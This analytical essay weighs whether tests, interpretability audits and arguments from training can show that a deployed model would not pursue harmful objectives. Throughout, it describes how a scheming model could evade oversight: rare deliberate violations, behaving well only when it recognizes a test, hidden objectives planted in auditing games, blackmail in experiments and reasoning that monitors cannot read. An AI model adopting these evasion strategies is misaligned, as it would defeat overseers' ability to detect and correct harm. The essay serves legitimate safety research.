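Many tests of disposition offer the model a chance to do something harmful, such as switching off its own monitoring, and record whether it takes the bait. Balesni and colleagues think that such tests could provide moderately strong evidence of alignment if three assumptions held:

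- The scenarios are varied, likely to bring out harmful behavior, and representative of use.
- The model doesn't decline the bait merely to appear aligned.
- The pressure toward scheming is much weaker in use than in the tests.

In 2024 they believed that nobody had yet satisfied these assumptions. The third is easy to overlook. Suppose employees discover that wording requests a certain way gets M to skip a slow approval step. They will share the wording, and M will encounter it more and more often. A random sample from the first week would then provide little evidence about M's behavior in the sixth month, because users will have been searching for M's weak spots.

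A harmful model could violate the second assumption in three ways. It might think the opportunity isn't real. It might think the opportunity is real but not worth the risk of getting caught, perhaps because it is waiting for a signal from other AI systems. Or it might adopt what Balesni and colleagues call a "rare failure" strategy, taking only, say, one in 10,000 good opportunities.

The last strategy works even if M can never tell a test from reality. As in the table above, M would have about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If one in 100 of its actions gave it a good opportunity, it would have 100,000 opportunities in a year and take about ten of them. Showing that M can't recognize tests is hard, and it still wouldn't show that M isn't pretending.

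The rule of three still applies to this strategy, since a deliberate violation with a probability of one in 10,000 appears in tests as often as an accidental one with the same probability. But the deliberate violation would do more damage, because a schemer would choose an opportunity worth taking, while an accidental violation happens at a random moment and may be harmless. An author who calculates a rate should therefore not assume that the violations are of average severity.

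### What happens when models recognize tests

Models sometimes recognize tests, and this can change what they do. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research studied covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. They used a method called deliberative alignment, which trains models to recall written rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. In a broad set of test environments unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

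The researchers also found that models were less likely to act covertly when their written reasoning mentioned being tested. In one training run, the share of cases with such reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. Part of an apparent improvement in behavior can therefore come from models getting better at recognizing tests.

A rise of that size couldn't explain the whole improvement. If o3 had come to recognize a fifth of its tests and behaved perfectly in those, with no change in the rest, its rate would have fallen only from 13% to about 10%. Recognition that the model didn't write down could account for more. The training probably did change how the model behaves, but we can't assume that the 0.4% rate would hold in real work.

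Lynch and colleagues found a larger contrast in their 2025 blackmail experiments when they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was a test or real. It blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. The model may not have believed what it wrote, and something else about a run could have influenced both the statement and the blackmail. Even so, an average over all the runs would be a poor guide to what this model does when it believes a situation is real.

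Counting such statements gives only a rough measure of recognition, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down, and a remark about a possible test may be just a guess. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research in which models, when asked, could distinguish transcripts of tests from others. This ability alone doesn't change how a model behaves, but it weakens the argument that a model has no means of treating tests differently.

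A test can also overstate the danger, because a model might do something harmful when it thinks the situation is a game but refuse to do it when the stakes are real. This does not hold if the model can mistake real situations for games, and the break-ins during Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests show why that exception matters. A test in which M misbehaves because it thinks nothing is at stake is therefore still evidence about a failure that could occur in use.

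### A proof that tests can't single out one disposition

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the worry about recognition into a theorem. It needs four definitions:

- An **evaluation regime**, E, is a finite test procedure. H_E is the set of interactions that it can produce, out of the set H of all possible interactions.
- An **alignment hypothesis**, θ, specifies how the model acts everywhere. It gives the probability π_θ(a | h, z) of each action a after the interaction h, given a signal z.
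- A model is **evaluation-aware** if its actions depend on a signal that is correlated with the test procedure, such as the wording of a system prompt. It doesn't have to understand that the signal indicates a test.
- A hypothesis is **verifiable** under E if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities to everything that the testers could observe.

Suppose two hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree about every interaction in H_E, for every signal that can occur in the tests, but disagree about some interaction outside H_E. The theorem is that no test within E can distinguish them.

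To prove it, take any test transcript in which the testers send messages o₁, o₂ and so on, and the model responds with actions a₁, a₂ and so on. For a given signal z, the probability of the transcript is the product over all steps i of

P(oᵢ | earlier steps) × π_θ(aᵢ | earlier steps, oᵢ, z)

The overall probability is the average of this product over the signals that occur in tests. The first factor depends only on the testers, and the second is the same for θ and θ′ by assumption. Every transcript is therefore equally probable under both hypotheses, so no number of repeated tests could distinguish them.

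The theorem is correct but not surprising, because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that θ and θ′ agree throughout the tests. The proof doesn't depend on evaluation awareness. A model that misbehaves only when it reads about payroll would go undetected by any suite without payroll tasks, even if it couldn't recognize a test. Evaluation awareness matters because it lets a model systematically behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, even when the tests cover the right tasks.

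Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behavior can differ between tests and use. Let I be the information that everything the model observes carries about which of the two it is in, measured in natural units, and let V be the largest possible difference in the probability of any action or set of actions. If tests and use are equally likely beforehand, then

V ≤ √(2I)

Suppose the observations amount to a single clue that would let the best possible guesser correctly tell tests from real use 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005, and M's violation rate in use can be at most about 10 percentage points higher than in the tests. That would be reassuring for a common behavior but not for a rare one. To limit the difference to one in 10,000, the company would have to make tests so realistic that the best guesser was right at most 50.005% of the time. It could hardly demonstrate this,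 particularly because any difference between test tasks and real ones counts as a clue.

One of the theorem's two illustrations is a simulated grid where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. All the test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half the deployment layouts do. One agent always tries to avoid the lava, while another takes risky shortcuts when it sees too few guardrails. Over 100,000 simulated episodes, both failed about 0.01% of the time in tests, but in deployment the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

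The second illustration uses a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. Santos-Grueiro trained it on about 1,500 examples to output the label "refuse" when the system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when it announced deployment. The model chose correctly every time on new requests. But when the announcements were reworded without changing their meaning, it gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and neither label in two-thirds of them. It had apparently learned to respond to particular phrases rather than to the idea of being tested.

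This experiment shows that a model can have such a switch, and that it takes little training to install one. Santos-Grueiro also uses it to answer the objection that training favors simple models without such switches. That is less convincing, because the training rewarded the switch directly, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one by accident. Because the switch failed with new wording, testers could have exposed this particular one by rephrasing the prompt.

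Santos-Grueiro's theorem shows that test results alone are consistent with more than one hypothesis. It doesn't assign probabilities to those hypotheses, and one may be far more plausible than the others. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that testing is useless or that a model that passes is probably deceptive.

### From safe situations to dangerous ones

Some situations are missing from the tests because they would be too dangerous to create. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about risks from advanced AI, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He is concerned with AI systems powerful enough to take control from humanity. In a September 2025 talk, he defined a dangerous input as a whole situation in which an AI system has an option with a non-trivial chance of giving it that control. Developers can train and test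 the system on safe inputs, but the system has to reject the dangerous option the first time the option is real.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale for M. The company won't give M the power to erase every customer record and backup just to find out whether M would use it. It has to infer the answer from situations in which M could do less damage or the power was fake.

Carlsmith divides the task into four steps:

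1. Get the system to follow instructions on the safe inputs that developers can test.
2. Make sure that it isn't deliberately misleading them about how it will behave on dangerous inputs.
3. Rule out other reasons why its good behavior might not carry over.
4. Give it instructions that forbid it to seize control.

Carlsmith considers the second step the hardest. A capable schemer would try to behave like a safe system, so watching its behavior may not reveal the difference. Developers can offer it fake opportunities to misbehave, but a system smarter than they are may recognize the fakes and wait. If they keep retraining until they no longer detect scheming in their test, the system may only have learned to hide it. Carlsmith thinks this is much more likely if developers train the system directly on the test results than if they use the test only to check finished models.

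If the second step succeeds, the third looks more like ordinary science. Carlsmith is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't shoot him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. He also imagines an AI system that could do its tasks much better by pressing a button for more computing power. Its developers train it not to press the button, but they can't test it with fans of the Miami Dolphins football team. They can still exclude fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills from the training, then test whether the system avoids pressing the button with each group. If it does, and it isn't trying to mislead anyone, there is little reason to expect it to press the button with Dolphins fans.

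The company could similarly train M not to use passwords it finds in emails and spreadsheets, then test it on passwords in chat messages and code comments. If M didn't use those passwords on the first try, that would be evidence that it also wouldn't use passwords in calendars, meeting notes and other places nobody had tested.

The comparison is limited because Dolphins fans are much like other fans, while a dangerous situation may differ from the safe ones in ways that affect behavior. The chance to escape all oversight could bring out tendencies that no smaller opportunity would, as power sometimes does in people. Carlsmith suspects that some of this uncertainty will always remain, especially if the system's capabilities and opportunities increase at the same time. He therefore recommends improving a system's capabilities while it still has no dangerous options, and testing the improved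 version thoroughly before giving it any. For M, this means the company shouldn't install a more capable version and widen its access on the same day.

Carlsmith requires the system's behavior to carry over only to the dangerous situations it will actually encounter, not to every conceivable one. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds that building a system to follow instructions safely leaves more room for error than building one to pursue long-term goals as hard as it can. Both points make the inference easier, because the evidence doesn't have to show that M's motivations are flawless.

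### Why tests can still shift the odds

Finite evidence always fits more than one hypothesis about unobserved cases. A valve that works every day except its first Tuesday in service would pass 500 bench tests, as a sound valve would. Engineers ignore this possibility because nothing in a valve responds to the day of the week. If the theorem were the only objection to testing M, it would be no more troubling than the possibility of such a valve.

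But the hypothesis that M behaves well only in tests is more plausible than that. M can recognize signs of a test, training may have rewarded it for behaving well where graders were looking, and other models behave differently depending on what they say about their situation. The reply that all induction has this problem therefore addresses the theorem but not the measurements, so the author still has to argue that this hypothesis is unlikely for M.

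Tests can help with this even if M recognizes some of them. Suppose a harmful M misbehaves in 1% of the tempting situations it believes are real, and never in those it recognizes as tests. The company gives it 10,000 tempting tests. If M independently recognizes 99% of them, about 100 remain that could expose it, and it has a 37% chance of passing. If it recognizes 90%, about 1,000 remain, and its chance of passing is about one in 23,000. A modest gain in realism can therefore make a clean result far more informative. This benefit disappears if M misbehaves only when it is certain that a situation is real, because a convincing test would not be enough to make it misbehave.

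Variety also helps because a model that responds to one sign of a test, as the Llama model did, will probably fail to adjust its behavior when testers remove or reword that sign. To pass a varied suite, it would need a more general ability to recognize tests, and the author can look for evidence of that ability. Carlsmith points out that researchers can test AI systems far more thoroughly than psychologists can test people. They can run the same model through an enormous number of situations, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after each stage of training.

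Once M is in use, the company can also sample its real work. If reviewers audit 300,000 randomly chosen actions and find no violations, M's violation rate is probably below one in 100,000, provided that the actions are close to independent and the reviewers would recognize a violation. These actions come from the deployment distribution, so the company doesn't have to argue that they resemble it. M may behave well because it knows about the audits, but that matters less if the audits continue. The main drawback is that the company gets this evidence only after M has had a chance to do harm, which is a good reason to start with work in which a violation would do little harm.

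### Which readings a clean result still supports

The difficulties affect the six readings of the goal differently. In the table, "yes" means that clean tests still substantially support the reading, and N stands for the conditions the author counts as normal.

| Difficulty | Record | Universal | Counterfactual | Rate | Dispositional | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far fewer tests than actions in use, but a fair sample | Yes | No | No | Down to about 3/n | Yes, if N is common in use | Weakly |
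| Tests that differ from use in their tasks or tools | Yes | No | No | Only for the mix of situations tested | Only if the tests match N | Weakly |
| A model that takes opportunities rarely, on purpose | Yes | No | No | Down to about 3/n | Yes | No |
| A model that recognizes tests and behaves well in them | Yes | No | No | No | Only if N includes signs of testing | No |
| Situations too dangerous to create | Yes | No | No | Yes, if they are rare in use | Yes, if they fall outside N | Weakly |

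Objections about unseen situations don't affect the record reading, because it includes no claim about them. The counterfactual reading is the hardest to defend because it covers every situation in S and allows no exceptions. An author could make it easier to defend by limiting S to a few situations and running each many times, but those runs could still miss a rare violation.

The dispositional reading holds under the rare-failure strategy, because a model that declines 9,999 out of 10,000 opportunities to commit violations does tend not to commit them. This is a problem for an author who chose this reading to express confidence in M's character. The mechanism reading does badly in the same row, since the model's restraint is part of a harmful plan. When M recognizes tests, the dispositional reading holds only in the mimic's narrower form, that M tends to behave well when it believes it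 is being watched.

In the last row, the rate reading still holds, but the reason should worry the company. If M has the chance to erase all the customer records and backups only once in ten years, it could do so and have a violation rate of just one in 100 million, because a single violation hardly affects the average.

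## Whether a model's internals or training can show how it would behave in unseen situations

An engineer can predict what would happen to a pane of glass under loads that nobody will ever put on it. Glass usually breaks when a crack spreads from a scratch or other flaw, so an engineer who knows the depth of the worst flaw can calculate the load at which a crack would spread from it. The prediction depends on inspecting this pane and on a theory of fracture that people tested by breaking many others.

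Some researchers hope to make similar predictions about AI models. If two models behave identically in every test but would behave differently elsewhere, they must differ internally, so inspecting their internals might distinguish them when tests can't. Lewis's account of dispositions also gives a reason to look inside, because it grounds a disposition in an intrinsic property.

### The linking premise

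Researchers use "feature" to mean a pattern in a model's activations that corresponds to something a person can describe, such as deception. The argument for M would be:

1. M lacks the internal feature F.
2. A model that lacks F would not pursue a harmful objective in any situation in S.
3. Therefore, M would not pursue a harmful objective in any situation in S.

The conclusion follows deductively, and it is the counterfactual reading of the goal, stated in terms of objectives instead of listed violations. The first premise corresponds to the inspection of the pane. The second, the linking premise, corresponds to the theory of fracture and makes F a necessary condition for pursuing a harmful objective. A capable model meets every necessary condition that concerns ability, so such conditions are of little use here, but F could concern motive instead.

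Both premises can fail. Researchers might overlook F, just as the engineer might overlook the deepest scratch. M might also pursue a harmful objective in a way that doesn't involve F, just as the pane might crack from sudden heat.

Rajcic and Søgaard give three reasons to expect such routes. Different networks, or different parts of one network, can implement the same goal in different ways. A goal can also depend partly on the outside world, as when a mouse searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. And a system may not represent its goal at all. In a study they cite, mice learned to track their progress through a task instead.

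In an experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

We can infer little about M from this result, because the classifiers compared the raw weights of separately trained networks, whereas researchers studying M can watch its activations as it runs, change them and observe the effects. The point about multiple implementations is more serious, because a single harmful implementation without F would make the linking premise false.

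### Anthropic's sketch of an argument from features

In 2024, Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. ASL-4 is a level in the company's scheme for classifying models by risk. All the evidence in the sketches is hypothetical, and Anthropic thought none of them fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

The first sketch uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. The developer lists concepts related to sabotage, finds the matching features, and picks out those of "high concern", such as intent to carry out a harmful plan. If one of these features becomes active while the model is in use, the system ends the session. The developer never trains the model on these features, because that could teach it to avoid activating them.

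To support the linking premise, the developer would study three "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately made harmful. Some feature of high concern would have to be active every time one of them misbehaved and inactive in harmless situations. Switching the features off would also have to stop the misbehavior, which would show that they help cause it.

The sketch also covers features that the autoencoder might miss. The developer estimates how many training examples it takes to plant a hidden trigger, and how many the autoencoder needs to learn a feature. If a trigger takes 500 examples and the autoencoder needs 100, a fifth of the training data would contain just enough on average, so the developer would use more to allow for chance. Anthropic assumes that a natural cause of misbehavior would need at least as many examples as a deliberate one.

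This argument needs a weaker premise than the linking premise above. The monitor checks each situation as it arises, so the developer doesn't have to show in advance that F will stay inactive throughout S. But the conclusion covers only situations that occur under monitoring, which makes it closer to the universal reading than the counterfactual one.

The sketch also addresses models that recognize tests. The developer tells the model that it is in an unmonitored conversation with a real person, then turns up features associated with treating a statement as true. The developer uses the same method to convince the model that it is being tested. If the model behaves worse in the first case, it was probably pretending to be well behaved during tests.

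Anthropic listed several weaknesses of evidence from a model's features. The feature for "intent to carry out a harmful plan" might also be active when the model writes about Voldemort. Features might change their meaning over a long session. Turning features up might put the model in such an abnormal state that its behavior is poor evidence of how it normally acts.

Researchers have since done parts of this. Hua and colleagues (2025) got a model that recognizes tests to act as though it were deployed. They used steering, which means adding a pattern to a model's activations. But later experiments, described below, found that steering can also produce false confessions, and that a feature linked to misconduct can be active during innocent work.

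### Searching for an objective that someone planted

The first premise needs evidence that a search would find a harmful objective if there were one. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. Their model's objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They trained it on documents describing 52 of these flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then trained it further to conceal the objective.

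Three of the four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data and that the team without this access failed. A developer has this access, but an outside assessor may not. The data may also be less useful in real cases, because training documents are unlikely to describe an objective that a model picked up by accident.

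AI agents can play the game repeatedly, which people can't do once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for examining internals and for searching the training data were key to finding it. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

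*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a replica of the model built using Llama 3.3 70B. Getting the original model to write the user's next message revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of samples, and getting it to continue a third-person description of itself did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the replica. But one internal feature was active when the replica exploited several quite different flaws, such as by recommending films or adding needless decimal places. The feature was also active on the documents that described the flaws, which suggests that the model had connected its behavior with what it had read.

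That is some evidence that an objective can leave a trace inside a model even when the model's answers don't reveal it. But in the original Llama model, the same feature was active mainly on technical text, including chemistry terms. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the objective, and they don't know whether the feature would have helped auditors who didn't know it.

The largest of these studies, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), is more discouraging about internals. It gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. It used two methods to plant the behavior and two to train the model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

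| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's part | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer must begin with | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. Steering toward honesty made results worse because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. Tools that examine or change internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession.

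Internals helped a lot in some cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when specific legislation came up. In one version of this model, the agent found the behavior in only one of 16 runs by conversation alone, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. The agent did slightly better with two of the tools that don't use internals, finding the behavior in 15 runs with each.

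The agent also failed to use some of the evidence it had. For example, the autoencoder showed features about programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have found the cheating. These success rates therefore depend on the investigator as well as the tools, and they may rise as agents improve.

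Anthropic had a better result on an easier problem when it tested whether its audits could detect overt saboteurs (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). A human auditor had two hours and about 2,100 transcripts from an automated agent to classify five models, and correctly identified all three saboteurs and both harmless models. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent lost it when combining thousands of transcripts. The audit looked at behavior instead of internals, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

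### What an unsuccessful search shows

Suppose there is a 10% chance that M has a harmful objective, and that an audit never flags a harmless model. If the audit detects 58% of harmful objectives, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it detects only 22%, the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest group of models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8%. To lower the chance to 0.1%, the audit would have to detect 99.1% of harmful objectives.

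AuditBench doesn't supply the figure this calculation needs, which is how often an auditor can tell a harmful model from a harmless one. Its agent knew that each model had a hidden behavior and always made ten guesses, so the experiment measured only how often the agent identified the behavior. A company auditing M wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

Planted objectives may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal representations. A tendency that developed over months of varied training might be spread more widely, so an audit that finds most planted objectives could still miss most natural ones.

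Planted tendencies could also be harder to find than natural ones. The models in AuditBench were trained specifically not to confess, whereas a model with a natural tendency may have had no such training. Anthropic's sketch similarly notes that teams inserting carefully constructed triggers could make the auditors' task unrealistically hard. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The sensible response is to test auditing methods on models with many kinds of training and give most weight to results from the kind M most resembles.

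### Features behind broad misconduct

Models can misbehave in ways that no one directly trained them to. Betley and colleagues trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause by using a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's activations before and after such training. They found several features that corresponded to badly behaved characters. The feature that controlled the misconduct most strongly was associated with toxic characters, and it could help predict which models would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behavior.

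This supports the idea in Anthropic's sketches that a model learns many personas from its original training text and that later training can strengthen a malign one. It is also better evidence for a linking premise than most auditing results, because the researchers hadn't trained the model to behave badly outside the narrow task and could change its behavior by changing the feature.

But the linking premise requires that nothing else could lead M to pursue a harmful objective. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been pursuing a passing score. A model could do the same while still in the character of a diligent assistant, and a search for toxic characters might find nothing. If the author counts using harmful means as pursuing a harmful objective, F must also cover such single-mindedness, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary persistence.

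A July 2026 paper from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes another place to look, a set of internal patterns called the J-space that a model can put into words and use for many purposes. When the pattern for "France" is active, for example, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic reports that these patterns help cause the model's answers in some reasoning tasks. When researchers stopped Claude from using them, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities.

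If M had to reason deliberately to carry out a harmful plan, parts of the plan might appear in the J-space even if M never wrote them down. But the J-space isn't involved in most of what a model does, so a harmful habit that required no deliberation might not appear there. An objective that M hasn't yet had a chance to act on might not appear either. The finding is therefore more promising for monitoring M in use than for showing beforehand that M has no harmful objective.

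### The argument from training

The company could instead argue from how it trained M. In the approach Balesni and colleagues describe, researchers first guess which properties of training might produce scheming. They test each guess by training models with that property and looking for signs of scheming, such as cheating to get a higher reward. The developer then trains the real model without the properties that produced those signs. One suggestion is to train models to care only about the very near future, since such models have little reason to scheme.

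Balesni and colleagues identified three assumptions behind the argument:

- **Coverage.** The researchers have studied a large fraction of the properties of the real training process that could plausibly lead to scheming.
- **Informative signs.** If a property produces no signs of scheming in at least some experiments, the model is unlikely to scheme.
- **Generalization.** A property that is less likely to produce those signs in settings where they are easy to measure is also less likely to produce them in the real training process.

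Several later experiments bear on these assumptions, though they weren't designed to test them. Before the work by Betley and colleagues, few people would have listed training on insecure code as a possible cause of broad misconduct, which suggests that any such list may be incomplete. In AuditBench, training made models much less likely to confess to their hidden behaviors, yet they showed those behaviors more strongly than the original model did, so the lack of a confession was weak evidence that a behavior was absent.

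In their replication of the auditing game, Sheshadri and colleagues tried two methods of training the model to exploit flaws. One showed it examples of high-scoring answers, and the other showed it pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. Only the second method led the model to exploit flaws that the researchers had left out of this stage of training. A small change in method can therefore determine whether a model learns particular habits or something more like a general objective, so results from one training process may not apply to another.

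The number of training runs also limits the evidence. If researchers train 20 models without any of the suspect properties and none of them schemes, the chance of producing a schemer could still be as high as 14% per run, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Lowering this limit to 1% would take about 300 runs, which may be affordable with small models but not with models as large as M. Observing many actions from each model doesn't lower the limit, because they all come from a single training run.

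The argument also needs accurate records of M's training, because a company can't rule out a property of the training that it doesn't know about. Companies are sometimes mistaken about how their models were trained, as Anthropic's correction about Opus 4 during METR's review shows.

### Testing what the training rewards

The debate-based sketch is an argument from training, meant to show that the rules of a debate reward correct answers. Anthropic's third sketch is also an argument from training, but for a simpler case in which the developer wants a trustworthy model to monitor other models. The developer has to show that training the model to be helpful, harmless and honest hasn't made it strategically deceptive. Anthropic knew of no promising way to show in general that a model isn't malign, so it tried only to rule out deception caused by this training.

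In the proposed experiment, the developer gives the model a scratchpad, a place to reason that has no effect on its reward. The developer adjusts the model so that it starts out deceptive in somewhere between 10% and 90% of its answers, then makes three checks:

1. Do the honest answers earn a higher average reward than the deceptive ones?
2. Does any type of deception earn more than the average honest answer?
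3. Does deception become less common as training continues?

The second check matters because averages can hide an exception. Honest answers might receive an average reward of 0.7 and deceptive ones 0.5, while one type of flattering lie receives 0.9. Training would make that lie more common even though deceptive answers receive less reward on average.

If all three checks go well, the developer still needs three more premises. The model must not have been consistently deceptive before this training. Any training that rewarded deceptive reasoning the model kept hidden must also have rewarded such reasoning in the scratchpad. Any change that made the model more deceptive in use must also have made it more deceptive in training. Even then, the developer can conclude only that there is no reason to think the model is consistently deceptive in use.

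Anthropic called these premises plausible but not watertight. For example, training might make a model rely more on planning, which could be harmless in training but lead to scheming elsewhere. The model might also have been deceptive 1% of the time before training and remain so if training neither rewarded nor punished the deception. That could change the results of a model that grades tests by at most one percentage point, which may be acceptable, but in M it could mean 100,000 deceptive actions a year.

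The experiment is still more informative than a list of what the developer intends the training to do, because the developer measures what the training rewards. A bad result on any of the checks would also be useful, since the developer could change the rewards before training the real model.

### When written reasoning becomes less informative

The scratchpad experiment, like many monitoring systems, works only if what the model writes reflects how it reasons. Written reasoning is the easiest part of a model's thinking to read, but a model can also reason in its activations without writing anything down.

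In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, according to company documentation quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that when the model misbehaves, its written reasoning contains less incriminating information. Written reasoning that shows no misbehavior is therefore weaker evidence that the model behaved well for Astra than it was for earlier models.

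In its safety overview, OpenAI also concluded that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but it gave several reasons not to overstate the danger. The evidence came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI saw no sign of the model hiding messages in innocent-looking text, so evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Astra was also less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions.

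These are reasonable grounds for thinking that Astra isn't currently hiding elaborate plans, but they don't restore the lost evidence. A task that needs little reasoning can still be harmful, such as deleting a record or leaking a file. The lower rate of violations is reassuring only to the extent that testers could recognize violations from the model's actions.

Changes in how companies build models could make the problem worse. Astra uses a looped design, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared most that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

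Defenders of the argument from internals can reply that it doesn't have to depend on written reasoning, since researchers can study activations directly. But researchers often use what a model writes to work out what its features mean, and the J-space interests them partly because the model can put its contents into words. If more of a model's reasoning becomes unreadable, researchers will have fewer ways to check their interpretations.

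### How strong the linking premise could become

Nobody currently has good reason to believe the linking premise for a claim as broad as "M would not pursue a harmful objective in any situation in S". Researchers have found features that control particular kinds of misconduct in particular models, but they have no theory explaining why a model without those features couldn't misbehave in another way.

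The premise would be stronger if switching off F stopped misconduct in models that were harmful for different reasons, including models that the people who identified F had never seen. Models that have misbehaved in real incidents would be especially useful, because nobody deliberately caused their misconduct. Researchers would also need to show that F keeps its meaning over long sessions and after further training. Even then, the support for the premise would be inductive, like the support that broken panes provide for the theory of fracture.

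A narrower premise could become credible sooner. For example, the company might try to show that M never copies customer data to an outside address unless one identified feature is active. It could test this on M itself by placing M in situations where it does copy data, switching the feature off and seeing whether the copying stops. If S contains only a few kinds of task and the company keeps monitoring the feature, it might reasonably deduce from "the feature is inactive" that "M is not copying customer data". It could not draw conclusions about M's other possible objectives from this.

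Evidence from internals can also help resolve doubts that tests leave open, even without a deductive step. In the earlier example, M still had a 5.5% chance of being harmful after passing its tests, because a harmful M had a 50% chance of recognizing them. Suppose researchers then look for internal signs that M was pretending, using a method that never raises a false alarm. Finding no signs would lower the chance that M is harmful to about 1.4% if the method detects 80% of pretenders, but only to about 4.5% if it detects 20%.
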